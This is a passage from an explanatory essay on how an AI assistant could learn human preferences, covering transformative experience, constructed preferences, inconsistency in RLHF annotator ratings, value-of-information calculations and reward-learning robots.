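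### Does using statistics mean ignoring yourself?

In her 2015 article, Paul imagines Sally, who has always thought that having a child would make her happy. Sally decides to stay childless only because she learns that childless people tend to be better off. Paul finds this bizarre, because Sally's own feelings have played no part. Paul also imagines Anne, who has always expected motherhood to make her miserable but has a child because she learns that parents tend to be better off. Paul thinks people can choose rationally about parenthood only if they ignore their own view of it.

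In her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*, Paul says that people want to choose authentically, "in a way that is true to ourselves". She compares choosing by statistics to obeying a moral code whose values you don't share. Pettigrew thinks the comparison is wrong, because someone who obeys such a code acts on the code's values, while Harriet consults a survey of parents to find out her own. She would stop relying on the survey if she discovered that the parents in it differed drastically from her in every other part of life, but she would have no reason to stop if she were simply deferring to the majority.

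Pettigrew seems right about this. Sally's case is odd mainly because she uses the average for everyone and ignores what she knows about herself. Her lifelong wish for a child is also evidence. A better survey would compare parents who had always wanted children with parents who hadn't, and might well support different advice for Sally and Anne. In 2015 Paul said that there was too little evidence to tailor predictions to individuals, and suspected that more evidence would help only to a limited extent. That suspicion is partly about what data can predict, so better data could prove it wrong.

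### When the experience changes the chooser

So far, Harriet's utilities have been fixed but unknown. Parenthood may also change them. Pettigrew gives the example of someone who now values time with friends more than time with family, but knows that this preference would reverse if he adopted a child. He may know both sets of preferences perfectly and still not know which to use when deciding whether to adopt.

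Pettigrew's proposal is to use both. In a later blog post, *Choosing for changing selves I*, he treats a person as a collective of past, present and future selves, with the present self making decisions for all of them. The present self should consider the others' values, though it may give its own extra weight. Even past selves may deserve some consideration if they made sacrifices that put the present self where it is. The overall value of an outcome is then a weighted sum:

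value = w₁ · u₁ + w₂ · u₂ + … + wₙ · uₙ

Here u₁ is how much the person values that outcome at the first moment of her life, u₂ is how much she values it at the second, and so on. The weights w₁, w₂, … set how much each of these valuations counts.

Suppose Harriet currently values life with a child at 3 and life without one at 6. If she has the child, she will come to value that life at 9. If she doesn't, she will still value the childless life at 6. If we ignore her past selves and give her present self a weight of w and her future self a weight of 1 − w, life with a child scores 3w + 9(1 − w) and life without one scores 6. She should have the child if w is below one half and stay childless if it is above, but the formula doesn't determine w.

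Giving more weight to selves that resemble the present one seems reasonable in some decisions but can mislead in others. Pettigrew considers a left-wing voter who expects to become right-wing, and it seems reasonable for her to vote by her current values and largely ignore her future ones. But if Harriet applies the same rule to parenthood, she may reject a good life merely because she would have to change to enjoy it. Asking which values she would like to have doesn't solve the problem, because her preferences about her own values can change too. She may be glad now that she puts friends first, and later be just as glad that she puts family first.

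Ignoring resemblance also causes a problem. In her 2019 reply, Paul observes that people who have had a frontal lobotomy seem content afterwards, but that this isn't a reason to have one. She also imagines people who become vampires and are delighted. Their testimony shows what someone would think after the change, but the person deciding isn't a vampire and may not want to become one. A rule that gives a contented future self a large weight may recommend the lobotomy. Giving all unfamiliar selves a small weight would avoid this, but it would also count against parenthood. To tell these cases apart, Harriet needs some view about which changes are acceptable, and she can't get it from how content she would be afterwards.

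Another objection to the weighted sum is that it assumes the utilities of different selves are on the same scale, so that a 9 from Harriet as a parent is worth one and a half times a 6 from Harriet today. If the parent's 9 is worth only 4.5 on today's scale, having the child scores lower than not having one, whatever the weights are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Paul raised this difficulty in 2022, and that research on how people with disabilities judge their own welfare suggests such comparisons are hard. Pettigrew has proposed a way to match the scales, but whether any method works is still an open question.

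Russell's definition of preference seems to avoid these problems because it leaves the decision to Harriet's present self. Her future self's happiness counts only as much as she cares about it now, which may be a great deal. Pettigrew's examples show why someone might object to this.

### What a million parents could tell Robbie

Suppose Robbie has records of a million people who decided whether to have children, including what they valued beforehand and how they felt later. These records are most relevant to Paul's claim that Harriet cannot estimate the value of parenthood without experiencing it. In her 2019 reply, Paul largely accepts that such information could help Harriet make this estimate, saying that expert advice "solves the value gap problem" by providing information that people can't get for themselves.

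The estimate would still have ordinary statistical weaknesses. Parents may feel pressure to say they are happy, so Robbie would have to allow for some misreporting. It would also have to decide which parents are enough like Harriet. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes an argument by the philosopher Moss that shows how much this can matter. If half of all people who give birth call the experience miraculous, but only 10 percent of those who decline an epidural do, someone who plans to decline one shouldn't expect a 50 percent chance of finding it miraculous. Moss argues that a person who can't rule out belonging to such an exceptional group doesn't know the odds for herself. That is a good reason for caution, but a rational choice under uncertainty requires only probabilities that the evidence supports, even if they fall short of knowledge.

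A more serious weakness is that each person in the records either had children or didn't, so Robbie can see how parents felt but not how the same people would have felt without children. Paul's article reports that, on many measures, parents with children at home were on average less satisfied than non-parents, though she calls the evidence mixed and controversial. Even a clear difference between the groups wouldn't show that children caused it, because people who had children may already have differed from those who didn't. More records of the same kind won't solve this, but following people from before the decision would help.

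The data also can't give Harriet the experience. Paul points out that you can tell a blind man that green will be his favourite colour if he gains sight, but he still won't know what green looks like. That may not matter for predicting whether he will be glad of the operation, but he may care about having that knowledge for its own sake when deciding whether the new life is worth losing the old one.

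The records also don't show how much weight Harriet should give to the person she would become. They might show that people who put their friends first, as she does, usually came to put family first and were glad they had children. In the worked example, that would help Robbie estimate the 9, but not w. Paul argues that someone who would be happier as a parent may still authentically choose to remain who she is, without being confused about what she wants. If Harriet refuses durian that she would love, she is probably making a preference error, but if she turns down parenthood after hearing all of Robbie's evidence, she may have understood the prediction and decided that she doesn't want to change.

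## Whether there is always a preference to find

In the cases so far, Harriet has had a preference for Robbie to find, even if it was hidden, mistaken or about to change. Many psychologists, and some economists, think that people often have no preference until someone asks for one. If so, some of Harriet's answers depend more on how Robbie asks than on what she wants, and Robbie can't fix this by predicting her more accurately.

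### Discovered or constructed

The economist Charles Plott set out the more hopeful view in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). His **discovered preference hypothesis** is that each person has coherent preferences which their choices don't always show. Sugden (2024) explains in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self* that, on this view, biases can sway people facing an unfamiliar task, but with enough experience and enough at stake, they come to choose according to stable preferences they had all along.

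The rival view, which the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic did much to develop, is that many preferences are **constructed**. People form them when asked a question, so how the question is asked helps shape them.

If Plott is right, odd patterns in people's choices should fade as they gain experience. Sugden and three colleagues tested this in the late 1990s and early 2000s by giving people practice, with real rewards, at tasks where choices tend to violate expected utility theory. The violations often persisted, sometimes even when people traded in a market. This counts against Plott's hypothesis, but it doesn't show that these people had no preferences, because someone can have a stable attitude to risk that violates expected utility theory.

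Daniel Kahneman objected that Plott used psychology only to explain departures from rational choice. He thought this was like studying optical illusions separately from accurate vision. People overestimate distances in fog because they treat blur as a sign of distance, and the same habit helps them judge distances correctly on a clear day. If preferences work similarly, Robbie can't subtract Harriet's biases and expect to find her true preference, because the same process may produce both.

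### Two bets and a swapped photograph

Lichtenstein and Slovic reported a striking case for construction in 1971. In a **preference reversal**, someone prefers one option when choosing and the other when putting a value on each. Suppose Robbie offers Harriet one of these bets:

- Bet A: a 90 percent chance of $10
- Bet B: a 10 percent chance of $90

Bets A and B are each worth $9 on average. Harriet chooses A over B. Robbie then asks what sum of money would be exactly as good to her as each bet, and she says $8 for A and $12 for B. A common explanation is that people think mostly about the chance of winning when they choose, but mostly about the size of the prize when they name a price, since prices and prizes are both in dollars.

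Her answers can't all be right. If A is as good as $8, B is as good as $12, and she prefers A to B, then she must prefer $8 to $12. No set of utilities fits all these answers. Asking again may not help, because she might choose A and put a higher price on B every time.

Experiments on **choice blindness**, which is failing to notice that one's choice has been switched, raise a different doubt. In 2005 the psychologists Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. Sometimes they used a card trick to hand people the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People missed most of the swaps, and many gave reasons for choosing a face they had rejected.

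*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports that people who judge AI systems' answers also fail to notice when researchers swap their preferences. When the researchers trained models on the resulting unstable judgments, standard performance measures did not visibly change, so a developer relying on those measures would not have spotted the problem.

Someone who doesn't notice that the face she chose was swapped for another may still have had a preference. She may have liked the two faces almost equally, or forgotten which she picked. She would be more likely to notice if a waiter brought durian instead of the chocolate cake she ordered. But choice blindness shows that people can give fluent reasons for a preference they never expressed. Robbie should therefore check Harriet's reasons against her actual choices, as Morris and colleagues did with their participants.

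### When neither film wins

Preference reversals don't refute Russell, because he can treat Harriet's choice of bet and her prices as imperfect evidence of what she would prefer after watching the two films of her possible futures. He expects that "in many cases" a clear preference would emerge long before she had seen every detail. He also says that experience may make weak and provisional preferences more definite, which partly agrees with the constructed view.

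Suppose, though, that Harriet watches films of the miner's life and the librarian's life, and prefers whichever she sees second. Russell could reply that the second film is fresher in her memory, and that what counts is what she would prefer if she remembered both equally well. That reply works only if she would then have a settled preference. Alternatively, experiencing the first life might change her, in which case each order would reveal the preferences of a slightly different person.

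Kahneman suggested a way to investigate such conflicts in a 2015 email exchange that Sugden later published. In one of his examples, people who have lost a theatre ticket on their way to the show are often unwilling to buy another, while those who have lost the same amount in cash still buy one. Kahneman had informally observed people answering both questions in a row. Those who started with the cash question said they would buy a ticket in both cases. Those who started with the lost ticket often refused to buy another, then switched to buying when they reached the cash question. He inferred that people see the cash answer as closer to what they really want.

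When people chose between public health programmes, Kahneman observed that their choices depended on whether the description counted lives saved or lives lost, although the outcomes were identical. People were dumbfounded when they saw that their answers conflicted, and neither answer felt truer to them. Kahneman wrote that in this case "preference is gone."

Robbie could likewise tell Harriet that her verdict on the films depends on their order, and ask which verdict she stands by. If she keeps giving the same reply, Robbie has good evidence of a preference. If her reply also depends on the order, or she can't give one, showing her the films again is unlikely to help. Kahneman thought people could often say which of their answers was truer, but Sugden doubts that there is a true self behind the answers.

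Harriet may also prefer neither film, whatever the order. She may be indifferent, or she may have what *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls a preferential gap, where she neither prefers one option nor values them equally. The paper's example is someone choosing between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom.

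A small bonus can distinguish indifference from a gap in someone's preferences. If Harriet is indifferent between the countries, an extra $100 a year for moving should make her prefer to move. If she still can't rank them, she wasn't indifferent. A single utility for each option can't represent this, because adding anything to one of two equal numbers makes it larger than the other.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention the alternative of giving each option a range of utilities. Suppose staying has a range of 4 to 8 and moving has a range of 5 to 7. If one option counts as better only when its whole range lies above the other's, Harriet has no preference between them. Raising the range for moving to 5.1 to 7.1 doesn't change this. But a third country that is both poor and unfree, with a range of 1 to 3, is worse than either. They also cite experiments in which people's preferences were incomplete.

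Russell accepts that a machine's knowledge of people's preferences will be incomplete. In *Human-Compatible AI*, Gardels quotes him as wanting machines to predict which life each person would prefer while being aware that their predictions are "highly uncertain and incomplete". Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a person's preferences can themselves be incomplete, in which case a machine could not fully rank that person's options however much it knew.

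They explain these gaps by arguing that people derive preferences from values and reasons. In their model, Harriet first evaluates each country separately for freedom, security and anything else she cares about, then weighs these judgments against one another before deciding. She may weigh them differently in different circumstances even if her values stay the same, and sometimes she may have no way to weigh them. A constructed preference therefore needn't be arbitrary. Robbie can still learn what Harriet values, and would learn more from this about how she would see an unfamiliar country than from a record that she preferred one place to another.

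Russell has a partial answer. He imagines someone who prefers plain pizza to pineapple, sausage to plain, and pineapple to sausage. No pizza will satisfy her completely, but if she prefers any of them to going without, a robot can still help by serving one. Similarly, Robbie can steer Harriet away from the country that is both poor and unfree. Russell adds that to avoid catastrophe, people need only be able to recognise a catastrophic future when someone spells it out. That seems right about human extinction, but it doesn't help Harriet choose a career. If she has no preference between careers, Robbie can't know better than she does which one she prefers.

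### What annotators' ratings contain

Developers of language models already rely on answers that may not express preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people called annotators compare or rate a model's responses. Developers train a second model to predict those judgments, then train the original model to produce responses that the second model rates highly.

In *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should check whether ratings express preferences before deciding how to combine them. They draw on research into **non-attitudes**, answers from people who hold no view. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people's answers to the same political questions, asked months apart, were only weakly related on several issues. Many of these people seemed to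 have no opinion, and later researchers suggested that such people answer to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

Ghafouri and colleagues divide annotators' responses into four types. The examples show the scores out of 100 that one annotator gave to the same response on different occasions.

| Type | What lies behind the score | Example | What developers should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference | 10, 50 and 100 for a polite reply to "Hello" | Exclude it or give it less weight |
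| Constructed preference | Whatever the annotator happened to focus on | 87 and 54 for a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model | Ask in a better way and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact | Confusion or inattention | 47 and 1 for a reply that only repeated the question | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | A real view, perhaps not yet settled | 63 and 85 for agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection is a good person | Use it for training |

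They propose four tests of consistency to help tell these apart:

- **Over time:** does the annotator give the same item a similar score later?
- **Framing:** does she give similar scores to different wordings of the same thing?
- **Order:** does she make the same choice when the options swap places?
- **Across items:** do her answers to different questions about the same value fit together?

The researchers ran the first test on PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of language models' replies. They found 44 cases in which an annotator had scored the same reply from the same model to the same prompt at least 15 points apart, with an average gap of 35 points. They classified 25 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference.

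The 57 percent figure is the share of inconsistent ratings classified as non-attitudes, not the share of all ratings. The researchers classified them partly by whether they thought anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, so it is unsurprising that they counted all 18 cases involving greetings and other generic exchanges as non-attitudes. But an annotator may care whether a greeting sounds warm, or may have scored it against other replies she had just seen.

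The team's broader estimates are harder to interpret. The team says that the typical PRISM annotator gave conflicting scores to more than half of the similar prompts she rated. But only 65 of the 136 conflicting pairs they started with involved identical replies, and scoring two different replies differently is not inconsistent.

One test of framing used PluriHarms, in which 100 annotators rated how harmful prompts were, from 0 to 100. The researchers found seven pairs of similar prompts and judged three pairs equivalent. An annotator's two scores for an equivalent pair were within 15 points of each other 71 percent of the time and more than 30 points apart 17 percent of the time. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, but 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

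Averaging over many annotators would remove some of these effects but not others. For two prompts about finding weaknesses in an app, 22 percent of annotators gave scores more than 30 points apart, but the differences cancelled out, leaving averages of 48 and 49. For the reactor prompts, the averages were 80 and 65, so a model trained on them would learn that one wording is worse. That would be a mistake if the prompts really are equivalent, but only one researcher judged whether they are.

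### What inconsistency can prove

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the less consistent PluriHarms annotators reversed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6 percent of prompts and shifted mean ratings by 13.2 points out of 100. Their own analysis supports smaller effects. The 13.2 points is the difference between the average ratings of the more and less consistent halves of the annotators. If both halves rated equally many prompts, removing one half would shift the overall average by half that, 6.6 points.

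The flipped verdicts come from simulated panels of five annotators. Panels drawn only from the more consistent half of annotators reversed the verdict on 17 prompts, and those drawn only from the less consistent half reversed it on 11, compared with panels drawn from all annotators. The paper doesn't explain how it gets from these counts to 18.6 percent. If that figure combines both counts, removing the less consistent half flipped about 11 percent of verdicts.

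A bigger problem is how the team measured inconsistency for this analysis. They grouped prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated for each annotator and theme:

inconsistency = variance of her ratings within the theme ÷ variance expected if the same number of her ratings were picked at random

A ratio well below 1 means that Harriet rated prompts on the theme much more alike than prompts in general. But different prompts on the same theme may deserve different ratings. If she thinks it harmless to ask how a school records grades but dangerous to ask for pupils' personal details, her ratings of privacy prompts will vary widely. She may look inconsistent for drawing a sensible distinction, even if she would give the same ratings tomorrow.

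Annotators with higher ratios also rated content as less harmful on average, with a correlation of −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as a sign that unstable judgments make the overall verdicts too permissive. The correlation might instead mean that people who draw finer distinctions find fewer prompts harmful, in which case filtering out these annotators would discard genuine views. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether filtering would produce better models.

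Repeating an identical question is a cleaner test, but a changed answer still doesn't prove that someone has no preference. Harriet may refuse durian on Monday and ask for it on Friday because she tried some on Wednesday. Or she may have been hungry on Friday or pressed the wrong button on Monday. If she chooses A over B in three quarters of the contexts where Robbie offers them, Ghafouri and colleagues would often count this as a weak preference. They also concede that having no opinion can produce the same pattern of answers as having a very unstable one.

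A person can give the same answer whenever and however she is asked, and still be wrong about what she prefers. Harriet may refuse durian every time, however Robbie words the offer, even though she has never tasted it and might like it. An annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" would also be consistent, though the developer may have meant something else. Test-retest reliability, which is how closely a person's answers agree when she is asked the same question twice, limits how well a machine can predict those answers, but high reliability doesn't show that they are true.

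### Unknown, weak and absent preferences

Harriet might say "I don't know" about durian, about two similar shades of paint and about emigrating. Robbie should respond differently in each case, but it may not be able to tell at first whether her preference is unknown to her, weak or absent. It can repeat a question later, reword it, add a small bonus to one option, or see whether her answers settle as she gains experience. Developers can repeat questions at low cost. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8 percent of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat, and calculate that repeating 5 percent would add $250 to a $5,000 budget.

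If her preference is unknown, as with durian, Robbie should look for evidence. It shouldn't treat her uncertainty as indifference, because she might love durian or loathe it. When a trial is easy and safe, it makes sense to start by assuming that she has a preference to discover, since one unpleasant bite is less bad for her than a lifetime without a fruit she would have loved.

A weak preference deserves some weight, but not enough to justify a large or irreversible decision. If Harriet leans slightly towards one shade of paint, Robbie can simply buy it. If her choice between two flats changes with the order in which Robbie describes them, it should describe them in both orders, show her that her answers conflict and ask which she stands by. It shouldn't pick whichever order produces the answer it expected.

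When she has no preference, more questions may lead her to make one up, which Robbie could then mistake for one she already had. She needs to be able to say "no opinion", and surveys show that adding a "don't know" option can greatly change the pattern of answers. For trivial matters, Robbie can pick any acceptable option without recording the choice as her preference.

Emigration is different because the choice matters a great deal even if Harriet can't rank the options. Robbie can explain what life in each country would offer and rule out any country that is worse in every way she cares about. It shouldn't choose among the rest by predicting what she would say if pressed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues count acts of will, such as forming the intention to pursue a particular career, among people's reasons for acting. By committing to one country, Harriet may give herself a new reason to prefer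 it.

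## Representing unknown preferences with probabilities

If Harriet has a preference that nobody knows yet, Robbie can assign a probability to each strength it might have. Pettigrew proposed this for people deciding whether to become parents. Robbie can also use the probabilities to calculate the expected benefit of learning more before choosing, and so decide whether to ask Harriet, let her try something or look for other evidence.

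### Vanilla or durian

Harriet wants an ice cream, and the shop has only vanilla and durian left. The example follows one in *Artificial Intelligence A Modern Approach*, the textbook that Russell wrote with Peter Norvig. She knows that vanilla is worth 1 to her. She has never tasted durian, but after allowing for its price, it will be worth 98 if she likes it and −82 if she doesn't. These numbers are utilities, on a scale where one point is worth a dollar. She thinks she is as likely to like durian as not, so

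expected value of durian = 0.5 × 98 + 0.5 × (−82) = 8

Since 8 is more than 1, she should buy durian. If she can't learn anything before choosing, only this average matters. If she were sure to find durian pleasant, with even odds of it being worth 10 or 6, the average would still be 8 and she should still buy it. *Sequential Decision Making with Adaptive Utility* (Houlding, 2008) makes the general point that someone facing a single decision should treat each uncertain utility as if it were known to equal its average.

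More generally, if she likes durian with probability p, its expected value is 98p − 82(1 − p), or 180p − 82. Durian is a better choice than vanilla when p is above about 46 percent.

### What evidence is worth

Suppose the shop offers a free taste, and one spoonful will tell Harriet for certain whether she likes durian. Half the time she will like it and buy it, and otherwise she will buy vanilla:

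0.5 × 98 + 0.5 × 1 = 49.5

The taste raises her expected value from 8 to 49.5, so its **value of information**, the expected gain from learning something before choosing, is 41.5. The gain comes entirely from cases where she would have bought durian and hated it. The taste spares her a loss of 83 points half the time, and half of 83 is 41.5. If durian were worth either 10 or 6, the taste would be worth nothing, because she would buy durian whatever she learned.

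Now replace the taste with an imaginary genetic test that is right 80 percent of the time, whether or not she likes durian. Half the time the test predicts that she will like it. Her chance of liking it is then 80 percent, durian is worth 0.8 × 98 − 0.2 × 82 = 62, and she buys it. After the opposite result, durian is worth 0.2 × 98 − 0.8 × 82 = −46, so she buys vanilla. Her expected value with the test is

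0.5 × 62 + 0.5 × 1 = 31.5

which makes the test worth 23.5.

Robbie could also ask her whether she likes durian. If she has no idea, she is as likely to say yes when she would hate it as when she would love it. The probability stays at 50 percent whatever she says, so the question is worth nothing. Robbie may do better by asking about something she does know. If her opinion of strong cheese predicted her opinion of durian with 65 percent accuracy, asking about cheese would be worth 10.

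Evidence can be informative and still have no value. If a test is right 53 percent of the time, a bad result lowers her chance of liking durian to 47 percent. That is still above the break-even point of 46 percent, so she should buy durian whichever result she gets.

| Evidence before choosing | Expected value | Value of information |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | – |
| Asking Harriet about durian, when she has no idea | 8 | 0 |
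| A test that is right 53% of the time | 8 | 0 |
| Asking about cheese, if it predicts with 65% accuracy | 18 | 10 |
| A genetic test that is right 80% of the time | 31.5 | 23.5 |
| A taste that settles the matter | 49.5 | 41.5 |

To choose between asking, trying and predicting, Robbie subtracts points for the inconvenience of each. Suppose tasting durian requires a trip across town, which takes off 20 points, while the genetic test takes off none because Harriet already has her results. Tasting now leaves her with 29.5 points and the test with 31.5, so the test is the better choice even though it is less accurate.

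Doing both the test and the taste doesn't help, because the trip to taste costs 20 and the taste would add only 16.6 after a good test result and 19.4 after a bad one.

### Putting Harriet's taste into the world

The calculation doesn't need a new kind of decision theory, because it uses what Russell calls a trick. Robbie splits eating durian into two outcomes: eating it as someone who likes it, worth 98, and eating it as someone who doesn't, worth −82. Robbie then knows the utility of every outcome and is unsure only about which one will happen.

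Houlding calls the hidden fact the person's "state of mind", labels it θ as in an assistance game, and averages each option's utility over the possible values of θ.

Like Pettigrew's weighted sum, this average requires the utilities to be on the same scale. But a person's choices determine her utilities only up to an arbitrary zero and unit, much as temperature can be measured in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Suppose Robbie doubles every utility for the possible Harriet who dislikes durian. She would still make all the same choices, but durian now averages 0.5 × 98 − 0.5 × 164 = −33, and vanilla averages 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.5. Vanilla now has the higher average, even though nothing about Harriet has changed.

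The computer scientist Craig Boutilier (2003) warns that decisions based on such averages are sensitive to how each possible utility function is represented. According to Houlding, Boutilier showed that the scales can be matched if every possible utility function has the same best outcome and the same worst outcome. That doesn't hold in the ice-cream shop, where durian is the best option for one possible Harriet and the worst for the other. Money solves the problem here, because a dollar is worth about the same to Harriet whether or not she likes durian. It might not solve it for parenthood, which could change what a dollar is worth to her.

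### Two people's worth of beliefs

Harriet and Robbie can have different beliefs about Harriet's tastes. Suppose Robbie has seen a good result from the genetic test and Harriet hasn't. She still thinks there is a 50 percent chance that she likes durian, while Robbie thinks the chance is 80 percent.

Each of them updates by Bayes' rule, which is easiest to follow using odds:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if she likes durian ÷ chance of the evidence if she doesn't)

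The good test result is four times as likely if Harriet likes durian, so it moved Robbie from even odds to 4 to 1. It would do the same for Harriet if Robbie told her and she trusted the test. Harriet can also inform Robbie. If she knows that a liking for durian runs in her family, and this independently doubles the odds that she likes it, their combined evidence gives odds of 8 to 1, or a probability of about 89 percent.

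Harriet now takes a bite and finds out whether she likes durian, but Robbie sees only her face. Suppose 90 percent of people who like durian smile at the first bite, and 30 percent of people who dislike it also smile, out of politeness. A smile triples Robbie's odds that Harriet likes durian, from 4:1 to 12:1, or 92 percent. If she hated it and smiled politely, the bite lowers her own probability to zero but raises Robbie's. A grimace would lower Robbie's probability to 36 percent, enough to make it choose vanilla for her next time.

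It was pointless for Robbie to ask whether she liked durian before she took a bite. Now she knows, so asking is the obvious thing to do. Robbie should often let her try something first and then ask about it.

Their different beliefs also lead them to value the same evidence differently. Before the bite, the taste was worth 41.5 by Harriet's odds but only 16.6 by Robbie's. If tasting meant giving up 20 in value, she would want to do it and Robbie would advise against it. Sharing the test result might resolve the disagreement. If it doesn't, the calculation doesn't determine whether Robbie may act on its own belief. Robbie also can't conclude that Harriet likes durian if she orders it when she thinks she is equally likely to like or dislike it, which makes it harder to learn from the choices of someone who is still finding out what she likes.

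### Buying things to find out

In shops without free tastes, the only way to try something may be to buy it. Suppose Harriet's chance of liking durian is 40 percent. It then has an expected value of −10, so she should choose vanilla if she will visit the shop only once. But if she will visit twice, she can buy durian first and then choose according to what she has learned:

−10 + (0.4 × 98 + 0.6 × 1) = 29.8

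Buying vanilla twice gets her only 2. The first choice is worse in itself but pays for information that improves the second.

Richard Cyert and Morris DeGroot developed this idea in the 1970s and called it **adaptive utility**. In *Some Examples of Adaptive Utility* (Cyert and DeGroot, 1987), they describe a consumer who tries different goods, or different brands of the same good, as an investment in learning her own utility function. The more she invests in the early periods, the sooner she learns it.

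Shoppers may behave a little like this. Houlding describes a study in which Tülin Erdem and Michael Keane analysed three years of laundry detergent purchases by American households. A model in which shoppers try unfamiliar brands partly to learn about them fitted the data slightly better than one in which they always buy what currently looks best. This is weak evidence that shoppers experiment in order to learn.

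Cyert and DeGroot thought adaptive utility could explain fads too, since people might abandon a product as they learn what they like. Houlding thinks it more likely that people's tastes change. In adaptive utility theory, θ stays fixed and only beliefs about it change, so the theory describes preference updates but not preference changes.

Someone's uncertainty about her future preferences can also show in how much she wants to keep her options open. If Harriet will get to taste durian before choosing, a menu with durian and vanilla is worth 49.5 to her, compared with 8 for durian alone and 1 for vanilla alone. If she already knew her tastes, adding the flavour she liked less to the menu would be worth nothing.

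Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, build a general theory of this kind of behaviour, in which a person acts as if she had coherent beliefs about which preferences she might have later. They show that the set of possible later preferences is essentially unique if each one follows expected utility theory. Their theory also allows her to sometimes prefer a smaller menu, as Ulysses did when he had himself tied to the mast. She doesn't have to report any probabilities, but an observer would need to know a great deal about which menus she prefers.

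### Which question to ask

Harriet knows some things about her preferences that Robbie doesn't, so it is often useful for him to ask her questions. But there may be thousands of possible questions, and answering them takes effort. *Making Rational Decisions Using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) describes a program that starts with a probability distribution over the person's possible utilities. At each step it asks the question with the highest value of information. It stops when the expected loss from acting on its current recommendation falls below a set threshold.

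*Utilities as Random Variables* (Chajewska, 2013) describes a program that estimates the starting distribution from a database of other people's partly known utilities, including real data on decisions about prenatal diagnosis. The method assumes that the population contains groups of people with similar utilities. It needed significantly fewer questions to estimate a new person's utilities reliably.

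Asking the single most valuable question at each step can go wrong when questions are useful only in combination. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) gives an example, retold here with fruit. Six unfamiliar fruits sit in a ring. Harriet likes exactly two of them, which are next to each other, but Robbie doesn't know which two. On average, a fruit she likes is worth 0.95 and one she doesn't is worth 0.05. Robbie can choose from six lucky dips, one for each pair of neighbours, and each gives her one fruit from its pair at random. He can also choose a safe seventh fruit worth 0.75.

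If Robbie asks no questions, each lucky dip is worth 0.35 on average, so it should choose the safe fruit, which is worth 0.75. Now suppose Robbie can ask about one fruit at a time, and Harriet says she likes the sixth. The other fruit she likes must be the fifth or the first. A lucky dip between the fifth and sixth is now worth 0.95 if Robbie has guessed the right neighbour and 0.5 if it hasn't, for an average of 0.725, which is still less than the safe fruit. If she says she dislikes the sixth, Robbie knows even less about which pair she likes. No single question can change Robbie's choice, so each has a value of zero, and a program that looks only one question ahead asks nothing.

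Yet two or three well-chosen questions will always identify the pair, and raise the expected value from 0.75 to 0.95. Boutilier subtracts only 0.02 for each question, so they are well worth asking. The solution is to plan the whole conversation as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a model for choosing a series of actions when an important fact is hidden, in this case the person's utility function. At each point the program can ask another question, or stop and make a decision.

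Boutilier also allows for wrong answers, using a fixed error rate of 3 percent in this example. That is reasonable if Harriet knows the answer and occasionally misspeaks, but not if she is guessing. Suppose Robbie uses the same rate when it asks her about durian. If she guesses "yes", Robbie becomes 97 percent sure that she likes it and expects durian to be worth 92.6, although its true expected value is still 8. If she guesses "no", Robbie buys vanilla, which is worth 1. Her average result is 4.5, so asking makes her 3.5 points worse off on average, although Robbie calculated that it would make her 38.8 points better off.

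### Robots that decide when to ask

Roboticists use similar methods to teach machines how people want them to behave. In reward learning, which Russell's colleagues at Berkeley helped to develop, a robot represents what a person wants as a set of unknown numbers and estimates them from her behaviour or answers.

*Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh, 2023) describes a robot that can interrupt a task to ask which of two actions someone prefers. It calculates how much each possible answer would improve its next action, and asks only if the best question is worth more than a threshold. Raising the threshold means fewer interruptions but more mistakes. In a driving simulation, where people might prefer different lanes, speeds and following distances, the robot performed better with fewer questions than one that asked at random or one that asked whenever it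 was uncertain. Learning the answer may not change what the robot should do, so uncertainty alone is a poor reason to interrupt.

Calculating the full value of a question would take too long, so Myers and colleagues used two shortcuts. The robot values each question as if it will never ask another, which can undervalue questions that are useful only in combination. It also values its current action as if it will know what the person wants by the next step, which is too optimistic. They suggest that the two errors partly cancel out, and the method worked well in their tests.

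Their model of how people answer is harder to apply to Harriet:

chance of choosing A over B = 1 ÷ (1 + e<sup>β(value of B − value of A)</sup>)

The number β sets how accurately people answer. If A and B are equally good, the formula implies that a person picks A half the time, and as the gap between them grows, she almost always picks the better one. This makes sense for someone comparing two driving manoeuvres she understands. But Harriet doesn't know whether durian is far better or far worse than vanilla. Because the gap is large either way, the formula implies that she will choose correctly at least 98 percent of the time, even with a β of just 0.05. In fact, a larger gap doesn't help her know which flavour she would prefer.

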